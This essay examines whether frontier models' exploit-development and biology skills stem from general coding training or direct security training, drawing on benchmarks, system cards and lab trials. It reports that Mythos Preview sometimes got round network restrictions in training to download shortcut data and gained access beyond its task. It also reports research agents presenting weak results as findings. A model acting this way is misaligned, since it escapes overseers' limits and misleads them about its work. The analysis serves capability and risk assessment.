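Exploit development depends more on knowledge that ordinary programming doesn't teach. A crash shows that a flaw exists, but an attacker needs to control what the program does next, despite the defences of a modern browser or operating system. A model would have to learn how to do this from security writing in its pretraining text or from training aimed at exploit development. Attacking a whole network also requires dozens of steps across several machines and, if the target is defended, avoiding detection.

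*Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which skill limits models at exploiting security flaws. It uses CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model gets a software project and a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. With 15 minutes per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 47 of 200 tasks in one attempt and 126 in eight independent attempts. When each new attempt could use notes on earlier failures, it solved 154 with less than half as many runs. The paper concludes that models can usually carry out a plan but have difficulty choosing what to try next.

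The researchers' results with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, support the same conclusion. It solved 23.5% of tasks without guidance, 32.0% when given the benchmark's own solution, and 39.5% when given a good strategy instead. (The paper gives 23.5% as the single-attempt score of both models, so one of the figures may be a mistake.) Coding practice should strengthen the habits of forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it. This evidence suggests that such general skills account for much of the work of reproducing a flaw. The study does not cover turning a flaw into a working attack.

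### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could fix flaws in important software first. In the announcement, Carlini and colleagues wrote: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements make the model better at both fixing and exploiting flaws.

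This statement leaves open whether the model practised on security tasks. "These capabilities" refers to the results described just before it, which are mostly about building working exploits. A developer could truthfully make the statement after training a model to find and fix vulnerabilities, or to solve small security puzzles, as long as it had not set out to teach exploit development. The word "explicitly" also leaves room for a few security tasks among thousands of others. The statement doesn't cover pretraining either, and public web text includes a lot of writing about security flaws.

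Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, neither mentions security tasks in its section on training data nor rules them out. The section lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. After pretraining, the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", with the stated goal of making it an assistant with the values Anthropic wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Mythos 5, has nearly the same wording.

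According to the first card, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training attempts and found that the model occasionally got round network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of attempts and succeeded in about 0.01%. An automated reviewer flagged the model in about 0.2% of attempts for gaining more access to its environment than the task allowed, for example by reaching a command line from a restricted interface.

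A rate of 0.01% would mean about a hundred successes in every million attempts. Anthropic does not report how many of them earned a reward, but any that did would have made the behaviour more likely. The model would then have had a little practice in defeating restrictions, even with no security tasks on its list of training tasks. The numbers are too small to explain the model's skill, but they show that such a list doesn't include everything a model practises.

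Anthropic also attributes the cyber skill to general skill without identifying the training that produced the general skill. In the system card, it attributes the identifiable gains to specific advances by human researchers, but it has not published the details, though it gave some to outside reviewers. Those advances could concern pretraining, reinforcement learning or something else. So even if the claim is true in its strongest sense, it is not yet evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code produced the skill.

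### Two exploits against 181

The comparison that got the most attention tested how often models could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web page code. Mozilla fixed the flaws in the next version of the browser. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

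In the formal version of the test, which the system card describes, the model receives 50 groups of crashes and makes five attempts from each, 250 in all. To succeed, it has to read a secret and copy it somewhere that normal web code could not. The test leaves out the browser's outer sandbox and other defences, so a success would not be enough to take over someone's computer. If the 181 successes come from these 250 attempts, the success rate was 72%.

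Almost all of the 181 successful runs, however, used the same two flaws, whichever crash they started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used only one, unreliably. Most of the headline difference therefore comes from exploiting flaws more reliably, rather than from exploiting more of them.

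Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspect that Sonnet recognised that these flaws were promising but could not exploit them, and that without them it explored others and had more success.

An exploit can require many steps to go right, so a large jump in the success rate doesn't need an equally large jump in underlying skill. Suppose that an exploit takes 30 equally hard steps and that Opus 4.6's two successes came in 300 attempts. Opus 4.6 would then have about an 85% chance of getting each step right, and a model that succeeds in 72% of attempts would have about a 99% chance. A general improvement in care and persistence could therefore look like a sudden new ability.

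Other tests show the same pattern. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's models on two benchmarks that university-led teams had built that spring. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other software.

| Test | What counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
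|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 known flaws | Triggering the described flaw | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploit | 2 (several hundred attempts) | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | Running code through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | Running code at least once in six attempts | 0 | 21 |
| Open-source projects, about 7,000 starting points | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |

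Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.6 at triggering a known flaw, the task closest to debugging. The gap may be smaller, because a later correction raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%. On the tests of exploit development, scores rose from almost nothing to a substantial level. In March, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 was already a very strong coding model, so this counts against the idea that skill at fixing flaws simply brings skill at exploiting them. Either exploitation needs an unusually high level of general reliability, or Mythos Preview learned something that Opus 4.6 had not.

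Results on ExploitBench suggest some kind of threshold. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 got any further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break through V8's internal defences. No other model did so even once in the standard harness. Six attempts at each of 41 flaws would make 246 attempts, and a model that failed them all could still have an average success rate of up to about 1%. So the older models may have been able to do it very rarely, as the reweighting account would predict, or not at all.

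Memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of this, although the flaws on these benchmarks are public. On one benchmark, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the published ones worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build that benchmark, had privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Previously unknown flaws in current software can't have been in the training data.

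Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks. The ExploitBench team checked Anthropic's results and transcripts on its benchmark. On ExploitGym, each model ran in the harness its developer recommends, so comparisons between companies also reflect differences between harnesses. Runs had a two-hour limit, and security defences were switched off.

### What else changed

The two models may differ in nearly every way. Leaked material reportedly places Mythos Preview in a larger class of model than Opus, but Anthropic does not give its size when describing its training data and process. A larger model can store more of the specialised knowledge that exploits depend on, and it may be better at long tasks before any reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic has not published results for the model after pretraining alone, or for a version with less reinforcement learning, so outsiders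 cannot separate the effect of size from that of reinforcement learning.

One way to test whether the cause is general is to see whether other skills rose as much. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, into an index that puts model ability and test difficulty on one scale, so that it can compare models that took different tests. On this index, progress sped up with Mythos Preview by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic starts the recent period. When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend line. That line had been rising 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it.

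*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to security alone. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The Mythos Preview figure is for the version that Anthropic's partners received. An earlier checkpoint was about level with GPT-5.5.

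The lead over trend is five months on the general index and seven months on the security index. These are close, given how wide the interval is. This is the best support for Anthropic's account, because a jump in one targeted skill would have left the general index near its trend. The support is still rough because the two indexes use different tests and scales, Anthropic may have included security benchmarks in its own index, and a larger model would also raise both.

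The security index has limits too. Epoch AI took many scores from companies' own reports and read some of them off charts. It also had to estimate the highest possible score on some benchmarks, because some flaws can't lead to a full exploit. For ExploitGym it assumed 65%, and found that any figure of 50% or more gave similar results. Much of the jump comes from the newest and hardest benchmarks. Strong models had little room left to improve on older ones, such as CyberGym.

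Among Anthropic's later models, newer ones are not always better at security tasks. On a private benchmark of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for the newer Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8's lower score, despite its newer training recipe, could be due to its size, a different mix of training tasks, or a deliberate attempt to limit the skill.

### The case is weaker for finding flaws

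Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some decades old. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. More than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed when Anthropic published the claim, so it withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that outsiders can later confirm that it had already made these findings at the time.

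Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and the same spending on an older model might have produced the same increase. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe, in the operating system OpenBSD, was found in a set of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

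If automatic tools check the results, even a model with a low pass@1 can find flaws when someone pays for enough runs. That would explain why Epoch AI found good signs that older models already had the skill. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw in a known piece of code may be much easier than finding it in a whole project, so the claim is weaker evidence than it sounds.

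The more telling case is curl, a data transfer program that security researchers have examined unusually closely. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. But curl is only one project, and it may have had few flaws left to find after so much checking.

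Anthropic's own test on open-source projects controls for the number of runs, unlike the figures for published flaws. Each model ran once from each of about 7,000 starting points. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for each of the older models. That is more than twice as many, but a much smaller increase than the jump in exploits. The runs may have differed in length and cost, and the total includes any crash, not just those from new and useful flaws.

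Epoch AI concludes that the improvement in finding flaws is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. A model that can build an exploit can use it to test whether a suspected flaw is real, so skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them reinforce each other. An overstretched security team would notice the improvement even if the model found no flaws that older models could not.

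### Independent tests of whole attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' security skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports rapid improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. No model completed an expert task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeds on 73% of expert tasks.

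Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, so AISI also built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 never completed the whole attack and averaged 16 steps.

The same two models differ much less in steps (16 versus 22) than in exploits (2 versus 181). The step count includes partial progress, while the exploit count includes only finished exploits. The network is also the test that depends most on what Anthropic calls autonomy, keeping track of a long job and recovering from mistakes, and it contains known weaknesses that don't require the hardest exploit work. One would expect a better general agent to make a steady gain there.

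AISI cautions against reading too much into the result because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to it. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems but says it can't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. In a second network, which simulates industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the office-computer part before reaching the machinery. A later version of the model completed the second network in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI.

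Scores in AISI's tests also depend heavily on the token budget. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens on the network, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit, so a smaller budget would have understated its ability.

This rise over several years, across several companies' models, could mean that security skill improves along with general skill, or that every large developer has added security tasks to its training. Both would produce the same trend, so outside testing can measure the hazard without identifying its cause.

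### What direct training adds

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi does train its models on security. Its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, 68% of them coding and 4% security. In the security tasks, the model gets a software project and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The flaws come from a public collection with tens of thousands of confirmed cases.

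As in mathematics, a program checks the answer, here by comparing the crash that the model caused with the crash on record. The attempt earns the reward only if the type of error and the place in the code both match. Large projects can crash in dozens of unrelated ways, so a looser check would reward the wrong crashes. Xiaomi rejected language models as judges because they gave different verdicts on the same answer.

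The table compares the two new models, Pro and Flash, with the previous generation. Pro has about a trillion parameters, and Flash has 310 billion.

| Test | What it covers | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Adding software features | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's own security test | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
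| SEC Bench Pro | Triggering complex flaws | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards an exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Complete exploits | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

Security scores rose sharply, but so did the other scores. Xiaomi had also changed the data used before reinforcement learning, the amount of reinforcement learning, the harnesses and how it graded attempts. It did not train a version without the security tasks, so we can't tell from the table how much that 4% contributed.

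The bottom two rows show transfer, because the only security practice Xiaomi describes is triggering flaws, and the models also got better at building exploits from them. It is unknown whether this improvement came from the security practice or from the much larger amount of coding practice. In May, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 ExploitGym tasks, or 17.5%, which is almost exactly Pro's score, although the two companies may not have run the test under the same conditions.

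The two new models also offer a rough check on the effect of size. Xiaomi trained both on the same mixture of tasks. They are four points apart at software features and about level at triggering known flaws, but Pro, the larger model, scores nearly twice as high as Flash on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. Similar coding skill, even with similar security practice, evidently doesn't guarantee similar skill at building exploits. The gap seems to come from something else about the larger model, such as more stored knowledge or better reliability over many steps. Two models are a small sample, and they differ in pretraining too. Still, if Mythos Preview is larger than Opus 4.6, this comparison gives a reason to suspect that its size accounts for some of the gains that Anthropic attributes to general improvements.

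Xiaomi ran a cleaner experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters. The model initially scored 5.7 on a small version of Xiaomi's own security test. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from the MiMo models, covering all four subject areas, raised the score to 31.3. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security tasks then raised it to 47.0. The last step isolates the effect of security training, but the test used the same kind of task as the training, so the result shows only that training on a kind of task improves performance on it.

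The study by Du and colleagues shows how much of that kind of gain might be possible without changing the model that attempts the tasks. They trained a separate planner, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, on 260 CyberGym tasks and left GPT-5.5 unchanged. The planner read the task and notes on earlier failures, then wrote a short strategy for GPT-5.5 to carry out. With the planner, GPT-5.5 solved 169 of 200 new tasks (84.5%), compared with 154 when it revised its own approach. The same planner raised GPT-5.4 mini from 45.0% to 60.0% and another company's model, GLM 5.1, from 58.5% to 71.0%.

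Repeated attempts with feedback raised GPT-5.5's score from 23.5% to 77.0%. Training the planner on security tasks added another 7.5 points, though part of that gain could be due to chance. The weaker models gained more from the planner. A strong general model may therefore already have most of what it needs to trigger a known flaw, given time and a record of its mistakes, while a weaker one may need to be told where to look. The training and test tasks came from the same benchmark and may share software projects, which would inflate the planner's measured benefit.

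Direct training can therefore add security skill. Xiaomi called security a training domain when it made up only 4% of the training mixture, and Anthropic's descriptions of its data would not reveal a share that small. We can't compare the two companies' models to find out how much security skill develops without security practice, because Anthropic hasn't said whether its training included any and Xiaomi never left it out.

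### The experiment that is missing

Two training runs from the same base model would answer the question, much like the pair that tested the effect of adding code to Qwen's mathematics training. One run would include coding and security tasks, and the other would replace the security tasks with more coding tasks, keeping the number of attempts the same. The researchers would then test the base model and both trained copies on finding, triggering and exploiting flaws that became public after they had collected the training data.

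Suppose, hypothetically, that the base model scored 10%, the copy trained without security tasks scored 30%, and the copy trained with them scored 40%. Two-thirds of the gain would have come without security practice. If the copy trained without security tasks had stayed at 10%, better coding would have made no difference, and a developer could control the risk by choosing the training tasks.

Xiaomi trained separate copies of the same small checkpoint on software engineering, security, office work and web design, and it has released the checkpoint and the tasks. But it reports a security test score only for the copy trained on security. Running that test on the software engineering copy would be an easy first step toward finding out whether training on code improves security skills.

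The experiment would be confounded because the shared checkpoint had already been trained on security examples. They made up 14.2% of the text used for its supervised fine-tuning, about 11 billion tokens, so researchers would have to repeat that stage without them. The model is also too small to reveal much about exploit skills, given that a model more than thirty times its size scored only 6.0% on ExploitGym. A frontier developer would have to run the exploit half of the experiment, and repeat it because a single pair of runs could differ by chance. It could publish the two sets of scores without revealing the rest of its training recipe.

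## Does the gain carry over to science, including biology and chemistry?

Finding a security flaw mostly means reading and running code, so coding practice could plausibly help. Science draws on several different skills, and practice on mathematics and code should help some much more than others.

### Four kinds of scientific skill

Practice on mathematics doesn't teach a model scientific facts, such as what a protein does, although it might help the model recall facts it read in pretraining or rule out wrong options. In the small-model experiments, mathematics practice changed scores on GPQA's science questions by −2 to +15 points and HeadQA scores by less than three points.

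Quantitative reasoning (setting up equations, making estimates and writing programs to analyse data) is the part of science closest to the training tasks, and frontier models seem to have become very good at it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two open problems in theoretical physics that Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2 solved. One concerned black holes in simplified model universes. A 1983 result showed that black holes form abruptly as large universes of this kind heat up. A 2003 calculation for very small ones was too laborious to finish. Fable 5.2 completed it, largely on its own according to Anthropic, and found that the transition is abrupt there too. Mathematics practice rewards long calculations with definite answers like this one, but the result can't show which part of the training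 produced the skill.

It is less clear whether the gain carries over to forming and judging hypotheses. A model that has learned to check its work might also notice when an experiment can't answer the question it was designed for. But in RLVR, someone else has already chosen the problem, and it has an answer, so the model gets no practice in deciding which of ten ideas is worth a month of work.

Laboratory work requires manual skill, careful observation and a sense of when something looks wrong. A language model can usually only advise the person doing the work, so its effect depends on whether the advice is right and whether that person can follow it.

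### Training on chemistry itself

A developer can also train a model on science directly. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) did this at FutureHouse, in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They started from a general Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and, without giving it extra chemistry text to read beforehand, trained it to solve 640,730 problems. They called the resulting model ether0. The answer to each problem is a molecule or a reaction, written as a line of text. One task is to alter a molecule so that it dissolves more easily in water, and another is to predict what a reaction will produce.

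Training had four stages:

1. The model imitated about 14,000 worked answers by DeepSeek-R1, many of them wrong, to learn the habit of reasoning before answering.
2. Seven copies each practised one group of tasks with RLVR.
3. A single model imitated about 186,000 correct answers from those seven specialists.
4. That model practised all the tasks together with RLVR.

The first stage can't have taught much chemistry, because R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks. R1's own reinforcement learning had included about 10,000 multiple-choice chemistry questions and a great deal of mathematics and code, but evidently this had not taught it to design molecules reliably.

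After training, ether0 beat every model it was compared with, including frontier models of early 2025 and models built for chemistry, on all the tasks with open answers. It also beat the average of four human contractors, who could use only a drawing program. On reaction prediction, it reached 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples. A specialised chemistry model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions reached 64.1%, and when Narayanan and colleagues retrained it on ether0's smaller data set, it never passed 30%. This fits the reweighting account, because ether0 started from a pretrained general model, whereas the specialised model was trained only on reactions.

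Narayanan and colleagues count 375 tasks, but the result is narrower than that number suggests, because 364 of them are types of multiple-choice question, which together make up only about 2.5% of the problems. On these questions, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. It beat the frontier models on them only when each prompt included a worked example.

Training in chemistry also made ether0 lose the original model's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this to the intensive reinforcement learning, but two rounds of imitation came before the final stage, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. The researchers also expect limited transfer within chemistry, because ether0 practised almost entirely on organic molecules. They don't expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal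 structures.

### A big jump in security, smaller gains in biology

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are the best-documented case of uneven progress in a single model. The number of working exploits against Firefox rose from 2 to 181. Anthropic found improvement on most biology tests, but none as large.

| Biology test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task, first | 0.79 | 0.81 |
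| Long virology task, second | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Critical failures in a written protocol, out of 18 (fewer is better) | 6.6 | 4.3 |

The two long tasks left little room to improve. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on another test, which measures whether a model can get around DNA suppliers' screening.

The last row of the table comes from a trial in which Anthropic gave biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus whose production method is already published. The biologists had PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors and the 10 who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The best protocol in each group had two. Anthropic had decided beforehand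 that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

An earlier group using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 errors, better than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread its hours over four days instead of three, so the comparison isn't like for like, but the gain over Opus 4.5 is only 1.3 errors. In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked without a biologist and averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists made little detectable difference in this trial. Anthropic also stresses that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

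The biology test on which Mythos Preview came closest to leading experts was the one most like programming. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, supplied a small set of unpublished measurements of how well RNA sequences performed an unnamed function. Mythos Preview had to build a statistical model of the data, predict how well new sequences would perform and design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Averaged over eight attempts, Mythos Preview beat three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction, but it did not beat the best person at either. Anthropic treats this skill as necessary for designing novel biological agents but far from sufficient.

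### Why Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold

Anthropic's rules contain two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. Anthropic finds it hard to tell with confidence whether a model has crossed that threshold, and applies the safeguards anyway. The other concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, made by a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones kept it below this threshold.

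The judgement rests mainly on ratings from more than a dozen specialists, who worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and scored its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Nobody gave it 4, which means it offers rare insights like those a world-leading expert might offer. Anthropic would have treated a 4 from a third of the experts as a serious sign that the model had crossed the threshold.

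The experts praised the model for compressing weeks of reading into one session. But they found that it tended to propose complicated plans over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and built on flawed ideas without challenging them. In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists used the model to draft plans for a catastrophe. Graders found technical gaps in even the best plans and saw no overall improvement over earlier models.

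The threshold is imprecise, however. Anthropic acknowledges that under a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help" to such teams by making people generally more productive. It therefore tested for a higher level of help, roughly equivalent to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably rewrite the threshold to match. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records an updated threshold for novel weapons, so conclusions from before and after that month may not be comparable.

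### How much of the gap comes from the way the tests count?

The exploit and protocol results differ partly because only the protocol trial gives credit for partial success.

The protocol scores can be converted into a stricter measure, the chance that a protocol has no critical errors. The biologists using Mythos Preview avoided an average of 13.7 of 18 critical errors, or 76%, compared with 63% for those using Opus 4.6. If every error were equally likely and independent of the others, the chance of a protocol with no critical errors would have risen 27-fold, from about 0.03% to 0.7%, but almost every protocol would still fail. To match the 72% success rate that Mythos Preview may have had on Firefox, the biologists would have to average about one critical error in every three protocols.

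Measured in steps completed, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in AISI's simulated network attack was 19 percentage points, not hugely more than the 13 points in the protocol trial. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the apparent unevenness between security and biology could arise because security has reached the steep part of the curve and biology has not. If so, biology could later jump just as suddenly without any sudden change in the model.

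### Later models, and OpenAI's results

The gap changed in the next generation. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as exploit development. In biology and chemistry, it again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

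In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 also had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold and that its chemical and biological risk was no higher than that of Mythos 5. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in security, and it again judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

For the models released since then, the published comparisons are mostly about security. Help Net Security reports that, on a test of 1,829 known software flaws, Claude Opus 5.5 (September) rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off and Mythos 5.2 (November) rediscovered 89.6%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) adds that the two are roughly level on Anthropic's other security tests. It also reports that, in biology, Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the structure of the protein shells of viruses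 used in gene therapy, and the method accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells. This is again computational work. Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, blocks most biology research requests and passes them to Opus 5, presumably because Anthropic regards the older model's biological skill as safer to offer widely.

OpenAI's ratings show a similar imbalance. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its own rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, attributes the rating to the model's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's recent models have stayed one level lower, at High, in biology and chemistry.

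Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports on GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved life-science organisations that uses the same weights with no added training. From GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind-6, scores rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomic analysis, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists. Large gains from a general model without a final round of specialist training look like transfer, but GPT-6 Astra's ordinary training may have included a lot of biology.

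GPT-Rosalind-6 does differ from GPT-6 Astra in how often it refuses. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. The two products have identical weights, so a low biology score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Refusals can't explain the results of Mythos Preview's protocol trial, because Anthropic used a version without refusal training.

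OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads the results as a slight decline on the High tests and a small net gain on the Critical ones. OpenAI kept the model's capability ratings at High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risk, similarly found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct improvement.

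### Novices in a real laboratory

All these tests take place on a computer, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with laboratory work, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy.

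Four of the 77 people with language models completed this core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference well within chance. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of those with models succeeded against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

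So the models probably helped a little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see somebody do the work. Over the eight weeks, the people using models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so it could not have reliably detected even a doubling of the success rate. It also used mid-2025 models, which were much worse than later ones at analysing sequences. In the DNA assembly task, participants needed the model to analyse sequences and pick materials, and it often gave them the wrong ones. They submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Analysing sequences is a computational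 skill, and less than a year later Mythos Preview was close to the best human specialists on a test of sequence design. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore give a different result on that task, but handling cells would still be difficult.

### When there is no answer key

Research also requires choosing what to test and recognising when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined these skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two machine-learning papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

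The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, then ruled them out using small or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent.

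Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

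Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading AI-written work and had already answered the question their own way. Developers have released stronger models since. But these weaknesses closely match what the biologists reported about Mythos Preview, which also elaborated on a weak idea when it should have dropped it.

Developers have begun to test this kind of judgement directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which avoids memorised answers. With so few results, though, a gain of ten points could easily be luck.

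### Missing knowledge or missing practice?

Two common explanations for why biology lags behind security are that biology needs knowledge and physical skill that code practice can't supply, and that biology tests are less similar to the tasks developers train on.

Physical skill matters in the laboratory, but it can't explain low scores on written tests. The biologists in Anthropic's protocol trial did no lab work, and they were reconstructing a published method with internet access. Lack of knowledge is a more likely explanation, since experts often leave details they consider obvious out of their publications. But ether0 is evidence against it as a general explanation. That model was given no extra chemistry texts to train on, began with very low scores on many tasks, and became better than the frontier models through practice alone. At least for designing molecules, the general model had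 mostly lacked practice.

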